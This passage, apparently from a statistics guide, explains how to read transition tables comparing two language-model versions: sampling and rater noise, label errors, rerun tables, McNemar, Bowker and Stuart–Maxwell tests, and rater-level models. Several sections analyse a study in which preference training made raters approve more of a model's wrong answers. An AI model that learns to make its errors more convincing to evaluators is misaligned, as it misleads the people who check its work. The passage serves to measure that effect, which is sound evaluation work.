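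Random sampling has a much larger effect. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model ten times on MMLU-Pro at temperature 0.3, a setting they chose because it changed the mark on about 20% of questions each time. The changes were far from evenly spread, since 5,604 of the 12,032 questions got the same mark in all ten runs. (The paper later gives the number of remaining questions as 6,807, when it should be 6,428.)

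At temperature 0.6, Harmon and colleagues found that losses and gains together made up 15% to 22% of items for each model. Without a second run of each model, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from sampling.

Models also differ greatly in how consistently they answer the same question. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave six models the same yes/no puzzles twice. The two answers agreed on 96.4% of puzzles for GPT-4.1 but only 64.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Changing a yes/no answer always changes whether it is correct, so more than a third of Qwen's items would have looked like repairs or breakages.

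A company may also alter a model's software between two runs without telling anyone. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave Anthropic's Opus 5 20 problems about steel beams under impossible loads, where the right response was "cannot solve". Opus 5 gave that response to three problems one day and to none the next, with the same prompt. On 18 similar problems about spinning disks, its right responses rose from nine to 13 in nine days. Chance could explain both changes, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the company had altered the software, so they based their conclusions on runs that started together. A developer comparing two models should also start their runs together rather than reuse answers saved months before.

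### Disagreement among raters

Suppose each of the earlier model's wrong answers has a 40% chance of approval, depending on who rates it. If two raters judge each answer independently, the both-wrong items will divide like this, although nothing has changed:

| First verdict ↓ Second verdict → | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16% | 24% |
| Rejected | 24% | 36% |

Almost a quarter of the errors look newly approved, and as many look newly rejected.

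The figure of 24% is a maximum for an average approval rate of 40%. If raters always approved the same 40% of errors and always rejected the others, no verdict would change. If half the errors had a 20% chance of approval and half had a 60% chance, 20% would look newly approved. In general, with $f$ as an item's chance of approval and $\bar f$ as the average, the share in each direction is

$$\bar f(1-\bar f) - \text{Var}(f)$$

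so the more the items differ from one another, the less noise there is.

Real verdicts seem to fall in between. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports on two language models that repeatedly judged which of two answers was better. On average, they reversed about 14% of their verdicts. The median across the 29 questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate reached 56% on one reasoning question. People judging single answers may be more or less consistent, but they too probably disagree far more about some questions than others.

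This affects how to read the limits calculated earlier from Wen and colleagues' results. In their first reading comparison, raters approved 41.0% of the both-wrong answers before training. Disagreement between raters alone could make up to 24% of those items look newly approved, which is close to the lower limit of 24.1%. So the limit shows that many verdicts changed from rejection to approval, but not that those particular arguments became more convincing. The rise in the overall approval rate is better evidence for that.

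### Errors in the correctness labels

A mistake in the answer key doesn't usually create a change, because the key is the same both times. On a two-option question, the mistake reverses the direction of any change, so a repair goes into the table as a breakage.

The formatting failures described earlier create false changes. In an extreme case, Kübler and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on the 5,000 maths problems because the scoring program misread its answers, so they dropped those problems for that model.

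Time limits on programs are another possible cause. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), most programs had 15 seconds to finish, but the researchers allowed 60 seconds for a task whose reference solution adds up long ranges of numbers. A program that needs almost all of the allowed time could pass on an idle computer and fail on a busy one.

The answer key may also depend on an unstated assumption. Yang and Wang's beams consist of two sections that meet at a support, and the key is correct only if the weaker section sets the limit there, which the original questions didn't specify. If the stronger section set the limit, 14 of the 20 "impossible" problems would be solvable. A model that switched between these readings from one run to the next would appear to gain and lose the ability to recognise an impossible load.

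### Comparing the two directions

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering an item correctly. If it answers twice, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$, and so is the chance of the reverse. The same reasoning applies to any two of the four states, so noise adds equally to changes in both directions on average. When Kübler and colleagues repeated their test, for example, they found 163 losses and 168 gains.

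The same study shows why the direction of the changes matters more than their number. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that replace some of the model's 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. One version (FP8) compressed the model's weights, and another (KV-FP8) compressed its working memory of the text so far.

| Compared with the original run | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Items changed | Change in accuracy, in points |
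|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| KV-FP8 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 |

The two compressed versions changed answers on almost the same number of items, but only KV-FP8 became less accurate, and an exact test supports this conclusion. A rule from earlier research treats changes on 5% of items as a sign of damage, and it would have flagged both versions.

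FP8 also changed nearly seven times as many answers as the identical rerun did, with no loss of accuracy. Even small alterations to a model's numerical values can apparently change its answers on items where the options were almost equally likely. Preference training alters those values too, so it will probably change some of these answers in addition to those that change because of what the model learns.

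Comparing directions still works when the model has changed. If an item's chance of a right answer goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the expected difference between repairs and breakages is

$$(1-p_1)p_2 - p_1(1-p_2) = p_2 - p_1$$

and the noise cancels out. The drawback is that this difference is just the net change, which the totals already contain, while noise inflates the gross change. For newly approved and newly rejected errors, the difference does still require item-level records, because the totals don't identify the items that both models got wrong.

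### When noise favours one direction

The two directions balance only if the conditions are the same both times. Suppose one group of raters approves 30% of wrong answers and another approves 50%. If the stricter group judged the earlier model and the lenient group judged the later one, 35% of errors would look newly approved and 15% newly rejected, even if both models wrote identical answers. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely.

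Cut-offs can turn a trivial change in ratings into a large one-way movement in the table. Suppose raters using the five-point scale from Wen and colleagues are exactly 50% confident in 30 out of 100 wrong answers, which counts as rejection. If slightly smoother wording raises ten of those ratings by one step, to 75%, the table gains ten newly approved errors and no newly rejected ones, although average confidence across the 100 answers rises by only 2.5 points. Reporting the average alongside the table would show how small the change was.

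Choosing items because the earlier model failed them causes the most severe imbalance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and a developer keeps the 50 or so that it got wrong as a test for the next version. The same model would get about 25 of those right on a second attempt, so the table would show about 25 repairs. It would show no breakages, because the developer kept no questions that the model had answered correctly. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The developer can correct for it by running the earlier model again on the chosen questions and using its new answers for the comparison.

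To save time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong across repeated runs, as these are unlikely to change. Doing this on MMLU-Pro removed almost half the questions but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 changes between the original model and KV-FP8. The share of questions that changed rose from 15% to 24%, so a rate from the reduced test doesn't describe the full one.

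### Rerun tables

The most direct way to measure the noise is a *rerun table*, a transition table for one model run and rated twice. The second run needs fresh answers and different raters. Here is an invented one for the earlier model in Examples A and B:

| First run ↓ Second run → | Right-approved | Right-rejected | Wrong-approved | Wrong-rejected | First total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-approved | 66 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
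| Right-rejected | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong-approved | 4 | 2 | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| Wrong-rejected | 3 | 3 | 13 | 41 | 60 |
| Second total | 79 | 21 | 40 | 60 | 200 |

The totals barely move, but 62 of the 200 items change state. Setting these changes beside those in the two examples gives

| | Rerun | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 12 | 11 | 31 |
| Breakages | 12 | 9 | 29 |
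| Newly approved errors | 13 | 29 | 9 |
| Newly rejected errors | 12 | 5 | 5 |

In Example A, there are no more repairs and breakages than when the earlier model answers again, so a developer would have little reason to look for lost knowledge. But there are more than twice as many newly approved errors as in the rerun, and few errors changed in the opposite direction. In Example B, the repairs and breakages exceed the noise instead.

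The rerun also provides a baseline for row shares. In Example A, approved wrong answers replaced 48% of the wrong-rejected answers, but 22% (13 of 60) would have changed the same way without training.

The later model also needs a rerun table, because training can change how repeatable a model's answers are. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's agreement with itself from 64.8% to 93.7%. A second training run with a different random seed raised it to 89.2%. Rerunning only the earlier model would have overstated the noise in the comparison.

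With both rerun tables, a developer can estimate how much the items' chances really changed. If answers in different runs are independent, the expected share of items whose correctness differs between the two models is

$$\text{average of the two rerun shares} + \text{average of } (p_2-p_1)^2$$

In the rerun above, 12% of items changed correctness. Suppose the later model's rerun also gave 12%. In Example A, 10% of items changed, so there is no sign that any item's chance of a right answer changed. In Example B, 30% changed, which leaves 18% for the second term. The square root of 0.18 is about 0.42, so a typical item's chance of a right answer moved by roughly 42 points, up or down.

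### Several answers and several raters

Collecting more than one answer per item reduces the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the noise from sampling a model's answers separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is usually larger, and averaging can reduce it. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis, about 8 in a paired analysis, and between 2 and 4 in a paired analysis that averages many answers to each problem. The gain from averaging is smaller at low temperatures, where answers vary less. All of Wang's data concern correctness, so the gain for raters' verdicts is unknown.

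Repeated answers to the same question don't increase the number of questions in the sample. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* ran each condition three times on 175 tasks and averaged the results within each task, so the sample size was still 175. Kübler and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where every rerun gives identical answers, researchers could make any small difference look as certain as they liked by counting the repeats as new items, even though the repeats add no information.

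Using several raters per answer also helps, but taking a majority vote loses much of the benefit. If each rater has a 40% chance of approving any given wrong answer, 24% of errors look newly approved with one rater per answer, 23% with a majority of three, and about 20% with a majority of nine. Recording the share of raters who approved is better.

A developer can then report how much each item's probability of a correct answer changed, rather than whether a single answer flipped. An item that the earlier model answered correctly nine times out of ten and the later model eight times out of ten has barely changed, but it could easily have been counted as a breakage if each model had answered only once. Ten answers still give only a rough estimate. An item whose true chance of a correct answer stays at 50% will often score four out of ten in one set of runs and six in the next, so only large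 changes are worth examining one by one.

Answers that a program can score are easy to repeat, while human ratings are slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise is to score many answers to every item by program and get a second human rating for a random subset. Having a new rater score the original answer instead of a new one isolates the effect of disagreement among raters.

### The correction used for labour-force flows

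Economists faced the same problem with the US Current Population Survey, which records each month whether people are employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. Interviewers contact some respondents again about a week later and ask about the original week. Comparing the two interviews gives a rerun table.

Poterba and Summers (1986) analysed 25,314 of these second interviews in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*. When the second interviewer couldn't see the original answers, more than 5% of people ended up in a different category. When the interviewer could see them, about 3% did, perhaps because some interviewers used the first answers as a guide.

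A single mistake can create two false changes, one when an interview puts a person in the wrong category and another when the next interview puts them back. Abowd and Zellner (1985) point out in *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows* that this depends on the mistakes being independent. If the survey made the same mistake about the same person every month, it would record no false changes.

Both studies correct the table by working backwards from known error rates. Suppose a scoring program mismarks 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its mistakes on the two models' answers are independent. Suppose also that, out of 1,000 items, 500 are truly right both times, 400 are wrong both times, 100 are repairs and none are breakages.

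| | True count | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 500 | 418 |
| Breakages | 0 | 82 |
| Repairs | 100 | 162 |
| Wrong both times | 400 | 338 |

The 82 false breakages come from three groups of items. Items that were right both times account for 45, because each has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 probability of an accurate first mark and a wrong second one. Items that were wrong both times account for 36, because each has the same probability of a wrong first mark and an accurate second one. Repaired items account for one, because each has a 0.01 probability of two wrong marks. The recorded difference between repairs and breakages is 80 instead of 100, so wrong marks can shrink the net change as well as inflate the gross change.

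Each recorded count is a known mixture of the four true counts, which gives four equations with four unknowns. If $F$ is the recorded table, $F^*$ the true one and $Q$ the matrix of probabilities that an item in each true state receives each mark, then

$$F = Q^{\top}F^{*}Q \qquad \text{and so} \qquad F^{*} = (Q^{\top})^{-1}F\,Q^{-1}$$

Applying the second formula to the recorded counts returns the 100 repairs and the zero breakages.

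The result is very sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the researchers assumed 8%, they would get 21 breakages, but at 12% they would get −24, which is impossible. Poterba and Summers had the same problem with men aged 25 to 59, where the correction made two of the flows negative.

For the whole population, their correction cut the number of recorded monthly changes from 12.6 million to 5.2 million. Abowd and Zellner's correction, for the same survey and years, reduced the various flows by only 8% to 49%. One reason is that they took their error rates from the interviews in which the second interviewer could see the first answers, and fewer mistakes were found in those interviews.

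The assumption that marking errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose the 10% of wrong marks came from a faulty key on two-option questions, so the same items were marked wrongly both times. The table would record 90 repairs and 10 breakages, which is nearly right, but the correction would turn the 10 breakages into about −112. Poterba and Summers tested a milder departure from independence, in which half the population made twice as many errors as average and the other half made none. This moved the corrected flows at most 16% of the way back towards the uncorrected ones, though more extreme assumptions moved some of them more than halfway.

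*The estimation of gross flows in the presence of measurement error* proposes a method that doesn't require error rates from an outside source or assume that errors are independent. The method uses other information about each person to model the errors and the true changes separately. For test questions, that information might include the subject or the length of the answer, but the method would depend on how well those features predict the errors.

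To use the simpler correction, a developer can have experts check a sample of the scoring program's marks for both models. Raters' verdicts are harder to correct because there is no true verdict to recover. If a rater believed a wrong answer, the verdict correctly records that belief, even if the next rater would not have shared it. The developer could treat the judgement of experts with unlimited time as the truth, but the corrected table would no longer describe whether ordinary raters accept a model's errors.

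## Paired tests and the question each one answers

Even when the model hasn't changed, the changes in a table rarely split evenly between the two directions. The invented rerun table had 13 newly approved errors and 12 newly rejected ones. Example A has 29 and 5, which looks far too uneven to be luck, but its split of 11 repairs and 9 breakages looks like it could be. A paired test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

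### McNemar's test as a series of coin tosses

The test uses only the *discordant pairs*, the items whose outcomes under the two models differ on the measure being tested. It leaves out the other items because they give no information about the direction of change. The discordant pairs are the repairs and breakages for accuracy, and the items that gained or lost approval for approval.

Suppose $b$ discordant pairs went one way and $c$ went the other. If neither direction is more likely, each pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and $b$ is the number of heads in $b + c$ tosses. On average it will be half of $b + c$, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b+c}$. The distance between $b$ and its average, measured in standard deviations, is

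$$z = \frac{b - \tfrac{1}{2}(b+c)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and squaring it gives the usual statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If each discordant pair is equally likely to change in either direction, and there are enough such pairs, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced the test in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947).

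The exact version skips the approximation and adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This *p-value* is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if neither direction is more likely. If $b = c$, it is 1. For accuracy in Example A, 20 fair tosses give nine or fewer tails 41% of the time, and doubling this to count both directions gives $p = 0.82$. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, note that the exact test's false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, but that the test is very conservative. The next section covers a less conservative version.

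| | Example A | Exact p | Example B | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: repairs, breakages | 11, 9 | 0.82 | 31, 29 | 0.90 |
| Approval: items gained, lost | 43, 13 | 0.00007 | 43, 13 | 0.00007 |
| Both-wrong items: newly approved, newly rejected | 29, 5 | 0.00004 | 9, 5 | 0.42 |

The statistic for approval is 30² / 56 = 16.1 in both examples, so a rise this large would be very unlikely by chance. Only Example A provides good evidence that raters became more likely to approve errors on the items both models got wrong.

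McNemar's test compares the number of repairs with the number of breakages, so it can't detect changes that cancel out. The later model in Example B can therefore give different answers from the earlier one even though the p-value for accuracy is 0.90. Comparing Example B with the rerun table does detect these changes, since Example B had 60 repairs and breakages and the rerun had 24.

The formula above counts uneven splits in either direction. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which counts only splits with more losses than gains, because they were looking for a drop in accuracy. For KV-FP8, the compressed version that lost accuracy, the one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.000017. Preference training could raise or lower accuracy, so a two-sided test is usually the better choice.

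### An interval for the size of the change

A p-value doesn't show how large a change is. To estimate that, give each item a score of +1 if it gained approval, −1 if it lost approval and 0 if its verdict stayed the same. With $c$ gains and $b$ losses among $N$ items, the average score is the change in the approval rate:

$$D = \frac{c-b}{N}$$

The squared scores add up to $b + c$, so the variance of the scores is $(b+c)/N - D^2$. The *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value because of the luck of the sample, is therefore

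$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{b+c}{N} - D^2\right)}$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below $D$ to 1.96 above it.

In Example A, both models got the same 89 items wrong, and approval of those errors rose by 24/89, or 27 percentage points. The standard error is 5.9 points, so the interval runs from roughly 15 to 39. In Example B, the rise is 4/69, or 6 points, with an interval from −5 to 16, which is compatible with no change but also with a rise large enough to worry a developer.

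### Treating the two samples as independent

A common shortcut is to calculate a standard error for each model's accuracy and combine them as if the models had answered different questions:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{N} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{N}}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. The formula gives 5.0 points for both examples, since their totals are identical. The paired standard errors are 2.2 points in Example A and 3.9 in Example B.

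The shortcut leaves out the covariance between the two models' results, which the full formula subtracts twice. The results are usually positively correlated, so the shortcut overstates the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues estimate that it makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large when accuracy is near 50% and one item in ten changes, as in Example A. With a standard error that large, they would have struggled to detect KV-FP8's loss of 0.79 points.

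The shortcut can also understate the standard error, though that should be rare. In the earlier example, the model switches from always answering B to always answering A, so it gets each question right either before or after the switch, but never both times. On 100 questions, the paired standard error would be 10 points, while the shortcut gives 7.

Error bars on each model's own accuracy can't solve this, because they depend only on the totals. Wang notes that one error bar per model can't, in general, work for every comparison on a leaderboard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between models' scores.

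The correlation is more informative than it might seem, because it restores the missing cells of the accuracy table. If $r$ is the correlation, the share of items that both models got right is

$$a_1a_2 + r\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)\,a_2(1-a_2)}$$

In Example A, the earlier model got 100 items right and the later one 102. The correlation is 0.80, which means both models got the same 91 items right, so there were nine breakages and 11 repairs. In Example B, the correlation is only 0.40. If an evaluation also reported the correlation, readers could distinguish the two examples, at least on accuracy.

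### P-values for the published false positive rates

McNemar's test requires the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. Wen and colleagues didn't publish those numbers, but the limits calculated earlier give a range of p-values.

Suppose each comparison had exactly 100 items that were wrong both before and after training. The evidence is weaker when more verdicts change, because the difference between the number of changes in each direction stays the same while the total number of changes, each treated as a coin toss, grows. The middle column below shows the counts expected if the two verdicts on each item were unrelated.

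| | Fewest changes | Unrelated verdicts | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 24 to 0, p < 0.000001 | 38 to 14, p = 0.001 | 59 to 35, p = 0.02 |
| Reading, general reward | 23 to 0, p < 0.000001 | 37 to 14, p = 0.002 | 53 to 30, p = 0.02 |
| Programming | 18 to 0, p = 0.00001 | 34 to 16, p = 0.02 | 48 to 30, p = 0.05 |

Even the least favourable table gives a p-value of about 0.02 in both reading comparisons and about 0.05 in programming. The last column is also rather pessimistic, because it would require a negative relation between the verdicts, with raters after training tending to reject the same errors that others had approved before it.

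The figure of 100 comes from the study's sampling plan and may not be exact. A hundred items with one verdict each would give whole percentages, but the published rates have decimals. 41.0% and 65.1% would fit 34 and 54 approvals out of 83, and the programming rates would fit 21 and 34 out of 71. No number of items from 60 to 130 fits both rates for the general reward, so perhaps some verdicts are missing or some answers had more than one rater.

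Fewer items would weaken the evidence. The least favourable p-value for the task-specific reward is 0.03 with 83 items but 0.11 with 71 programs, so in the worst case the programming result would not be statistically significant.

All these figures also assume that the items are independent, but each rater judged many of them. This problem affects every test in this section, including those for the full table.

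### Tests for all sixteen cells

Two tests extend McNemar's to all four states. The *Stuart–Maxwell test* checks whether the four row totals differ from the matching column totals by more than chance would explain. In Example A the differences are −6, 4, −24 and 26. They must add up to zero, so only three can vary freely, and the test has three *degrees of freedom*. Put any three of them in a column $d$, and the statistic is

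$$T = d^{\top}V^{-1}d$$

The matrix $V$ takes the place of $b + c$ in McNemar's formula. Each diagonal entry is the number of items that entered or left a state, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number that moved between two states in either direction.

*Bowker's test* checks whether the table is symmetric, with as many items moving from each state to another as moving back. It calculates McNemar's statistic for every pair of mirrored cells and adds up the results:

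$$T = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij} - n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij} + n_{ji}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of items that went from state $i$ to state $j$. Four states make six pairs, so the test has six degrees of freedom, or fewer if both cells of a pair are empty.

| | Stuart–Maxwell | Bowker |
|---|---|---|
| Example A | 17.7, p = 0.0005 | 18.8, p = 0.005 |
| Example B | 22.8, p = 0.00005 | 34.2, p = 0.000006 |

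The two examples have the same totals but different Stuart–Maxwell statistics, because $V$ depends on the individual cells. The invented rerun table has a Bowker statistic of only 0.6, so Bowker's test is a reasonable first check on whether a transition table contains anything besides noise.

A significant result doesn't show which cells are responsible. The manual page for *symmetry*, a command in the statistics program Stata, shows how to find them by listing how much each pair of cells contributes to the statistic. Its example is a survey that asked 344 people, before and after the Iran-Contra affair became public, whether they agreed with President Reagan's handling of foreign affairs. Bowker's statistic was 14.9, and 9.3 of that came from the 56 people who switched from agreeing to disagreeing and the 28 who did the opposite.

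In Example A, 16.9 of the 18.8 comes from newly approved and newly rejected errors. In Example B they contribute only 1.1. Most of its statistic comes from two other pairs of cells:

- 24 items went from wrong-rejected to right-approved and two went back, which contributes 18.6.
- 23 items went from right-approved to wrong-approved and four went back, which contributes 13.4.

A developer would be pleased about the first and alarmed by the second, but both raise the statistic. Yarnold (2015) notes in *UniODA vs. Bowker's Test for Symmetry* that the test has no direction. If Example A had 5 newly approved errors and 29 newly rejected ones, its Bowker statistic would be the same.

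Equal totals don't guarantee symmetry. Suppose ten items go from right-approved to wrong-approved, ten from wrong-approved to wrong-rejected and ten from wrong-rejected to right-approved, and the rest don't change. Every state loses ten items and gains ten, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is zero. The Bowker statistic is 30, with three degrees of freedom because the other three pairs are empty, and the p-value is about 0.000001. A perfectly symmetric table, however, always has equal totals.

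Testing six pairs of cells separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, points out that six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. He recommends running one overall test first, then individual comparisons with a correction. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. For newly approved errors in Example A, it raises the p-value from 0.00004 to about 0.0002.

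Someone who cared only about newly approved errors from the start should skip Bowker's overall test. It also covers five other pairs of cells, which is why its p-value for Example A is more than a hundred times larger than that of McNemar's test on the one pair of interest.

### Several pairs from one item

Counting repeats of a question as new items can badly distort a p-value. Suppose the developer in Example B asked each question in five wordings, and the verdicts for each question were the same across all five. The table would have 45 newly approved errors and 25 newly rejected ones instead of nine and five, and the p-value would fall from 0.42 to about 0.02.

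Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, warns of a milder form of this problem in his own study. He tested six models on changing how small programs behave by editing their binary code directly. Each model did 100 tasks with five amounts of information about the source code, each with and without a listing that translates the binary code into readable instructions. This gives 500 pairs per model for measuring whether the listing helps, but they come from only 100 tasks. Chacón Sartori applied the exact McNemar test to the 500 pairs, stated that this treats dependent pairs as independent, and also counted the tasks on which each model did better or worse with the listing.

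Those counts make it possible to repeat the test with one coin toss per task:

| | Pairs: solved only with listing, only without | Exact p | Tasks: better with listing, worse | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 57, 14 | 0.0000003 | 29, 4 | 0.00001 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9, 2 | 0.065 | 6, 1 | 0.125 |

These p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. Correction raises Qwen's about fortyfold, but it is still tiny, so the study's conclusion that the listing helped Qwen holds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved nearly everything with or without the listing, and correction moves its p-value from close to the usual 0.05 threshold to well above it.

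Counting tasks up and down discards the size of each change. A method by Durkalski and colleagues keeps it. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used it to compare 33 patients' answers with those of a relative, where each patient and relative answered many of the same questions. If group $k$ supplies $n_k$ pairs, of which $b_k$ went one way and $c_k$ the other, its net share is $s_k = (b_k - c_k)/n_k$. The statistic is

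$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

With one pair per group, every $s_k$ is +1, −1 or 0, and the formula becomes McNemar's. With five identical copies of each pair, $s_k$ takes the same values, so the copies have no effect. *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules on the Ultrasound Console* adjusts the Stuart–Maxwell test in a similar way for patients who had more than one nodule.

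Another remedy is to *bootstrap* the difference. A researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Each item must be drawn with all its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because different wordings of a question are not independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

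### Many items judged by one rater

Raters are harder to account for than repeated items. Wen and colleagues had different people rate an item's two answers, so each pair of verdicts comes from two raters. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had a similar structure and grouped its cases by pair of readers. But 35 raters form 595 possible pairs, so with about 100 items, few groups would contain more than one item and grouping would help very little.

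A rater who approves almost everything does limited harm if they judge similar numbers of answers from both models, since their leniency raises both approval rates. Raters who respond differently from one another to the change between models are a bigger problem. If the later model writes longer arguments, some raters may find them persuasive and others tiresome. The average then depends on which raters were hired, and giving the same raters more items won't remove that dependence.

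In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate emojis that eight models had chosen to sum up 290 sentences. Paired tests with the sentence as the unit found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, while tests with the rater as the unit found none. A test with three raters can hardly detect anything, so the second result alone doesn't show that the models were equally good. But all three raters favoured the same model in only five of the 28 pairs, and removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

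A test over items estimates whether these raters would approve more of the later model's errors on new questions, while a test over raters estimates whether other people would do so. Generalising to users requires both tests.

#### One difference per rater

The simplest test over raters takes the difference between each person's approval or error rates for the two models and treats it as a single observation. Wen and colleagues ran paired tests of this kind on raters' error rates. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the later model's programs, and if the tenth made fewer, the exact p-value from the coin-toss argument is 0.02.

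This analysis is easy to explain and allows for raters who react differently. Its main weakness is that it breaks up the item pairs, because each rater judges the earlier model on some questions and the later model on others. A rater who happened to get harder questions for the later model would seem to have been misled by it. The analysis also needs many verdicts from each rater. If each answer had one rater, 100 both-wrong items would give each of the 35 raters about six verdicts, or three per model, which is too few for a meaningful false positive rate. The error rates that Wen and colleagues tested include right answers that raters rejected, so their p-values do not directly test the rise in approved errors.

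#### Resampling items and raters

A bootstrap can resample both items and raters. If an item is drawn twice and a rater three times, that rater's verdict on that item counts six times. The researcher then calculates the two approval rates from the weighted verdicts. The resulting interval includes uncertainty about both items and raters, and it requires few assumptions about how either varies. It tends to be somewhat too wide, because both draws include the noise in individual verdicts.

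The analysis has to keep track of which rater gave each verdict. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that tracked raters' behaviour across items with simulations that drew raters afresh for each item. Tracking raters produced higher p-values and required more ratings to reach a significant result.

#### A logistic model

The third option is to model every verdict. A *logistic model* works with the odds of approval, which are the probability of approval divided by the probability of rejection:

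$$\log(\text{odds of approval}) = \alpha + \beta L + u_{\text{item}} + v_{\text{rater}} + w_{\text{rater}}L$$

$L$ is 1 for the later model's answers and 0 for the earlier model's, and $\beta$ is the change of interest. The item term $u$ allows errors to be easier to believe on some questions than on others, and the rater term $v$ allows some raters to be more lenient. $w$ allows each rater to respond differently to the later model.

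McNemar's test is closely related to this model. Without the rater terms, the probability of rejection followed by approval on any item is $e^{\beta}$ times the probability of approval followed by rejection, no matter how believable errors on that item are. The ratio of the two counts therefore estimates $e^{\beta}$. In Example A the ratio is 29/5 = 5.8, which would raise a wrong answer's chance of approval from 20% to 59%, or from 50% to 85%. In Example B it is 9/5 = 1.8. If $\beta$ is zero, the two directions are equally likely, which is the null hypothesis of McNemar's test.

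The model can use every verdict, even when the other verdict on the same item is missing, and it separates leniency from the effect of the later model. But it is easy to specify wrongly. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, he first used a linear version with a term for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests. When scores are either right or wrong, he recommends checking the results with a logistic model or a rank-based test.

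Leaving out $w$ is the more dangerous mistake because it makes the result look more certain than it is. A model with only $u$ and $v$ assumes that the later model's answers affect every rater equally, but the effect plainly differed among Sadab and Sakhawat's raters. Ten programmers are probably too few to estimate well how much $w$ varies. With a panel that small, a researcher should report each person's two approval rates alongside any p-value, so that readers can see whether the rise came from most of the panel or from two or three members.

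## Cells with few items, sample size and weighting

Ten of the sixteen cells in Example A hold five items or fewer. One of them holds a single item, so a different verdict on one item could empty the cell or double its count. Such small counts limit which tests a researcher can use, and some cells are too small for any test.

### Tests for a handful of discordant pairs

McNemar's test usually gets its p-value by comparing its statistic with the chi-squared distribution, which is continuous. With few discordant pairs, the statistic can take only a few values. Five pairs can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives a statistic of 5, 1.8 or 0.2. The chi-squared distribution gives a 2.5% probability for a value of 5 or more, but the exact probability is 6.25% if each pair independently has an even chance of going either way.

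Bowker's test has the same weakness because it adds up six such statistics. In Example A, four of the six pairs of mirrored cells hold seven items or fewer between them. The overall result is still fairly safe, since most of the total statistic comes from the 34 newly approved and newly rejected errors. For a sparser table, a researcher can avoid relying on the chi-squared curve by randomly assigning each off-diagonal item to its own cell or the mirrored one with equal probability, recalculating the statistic, and repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

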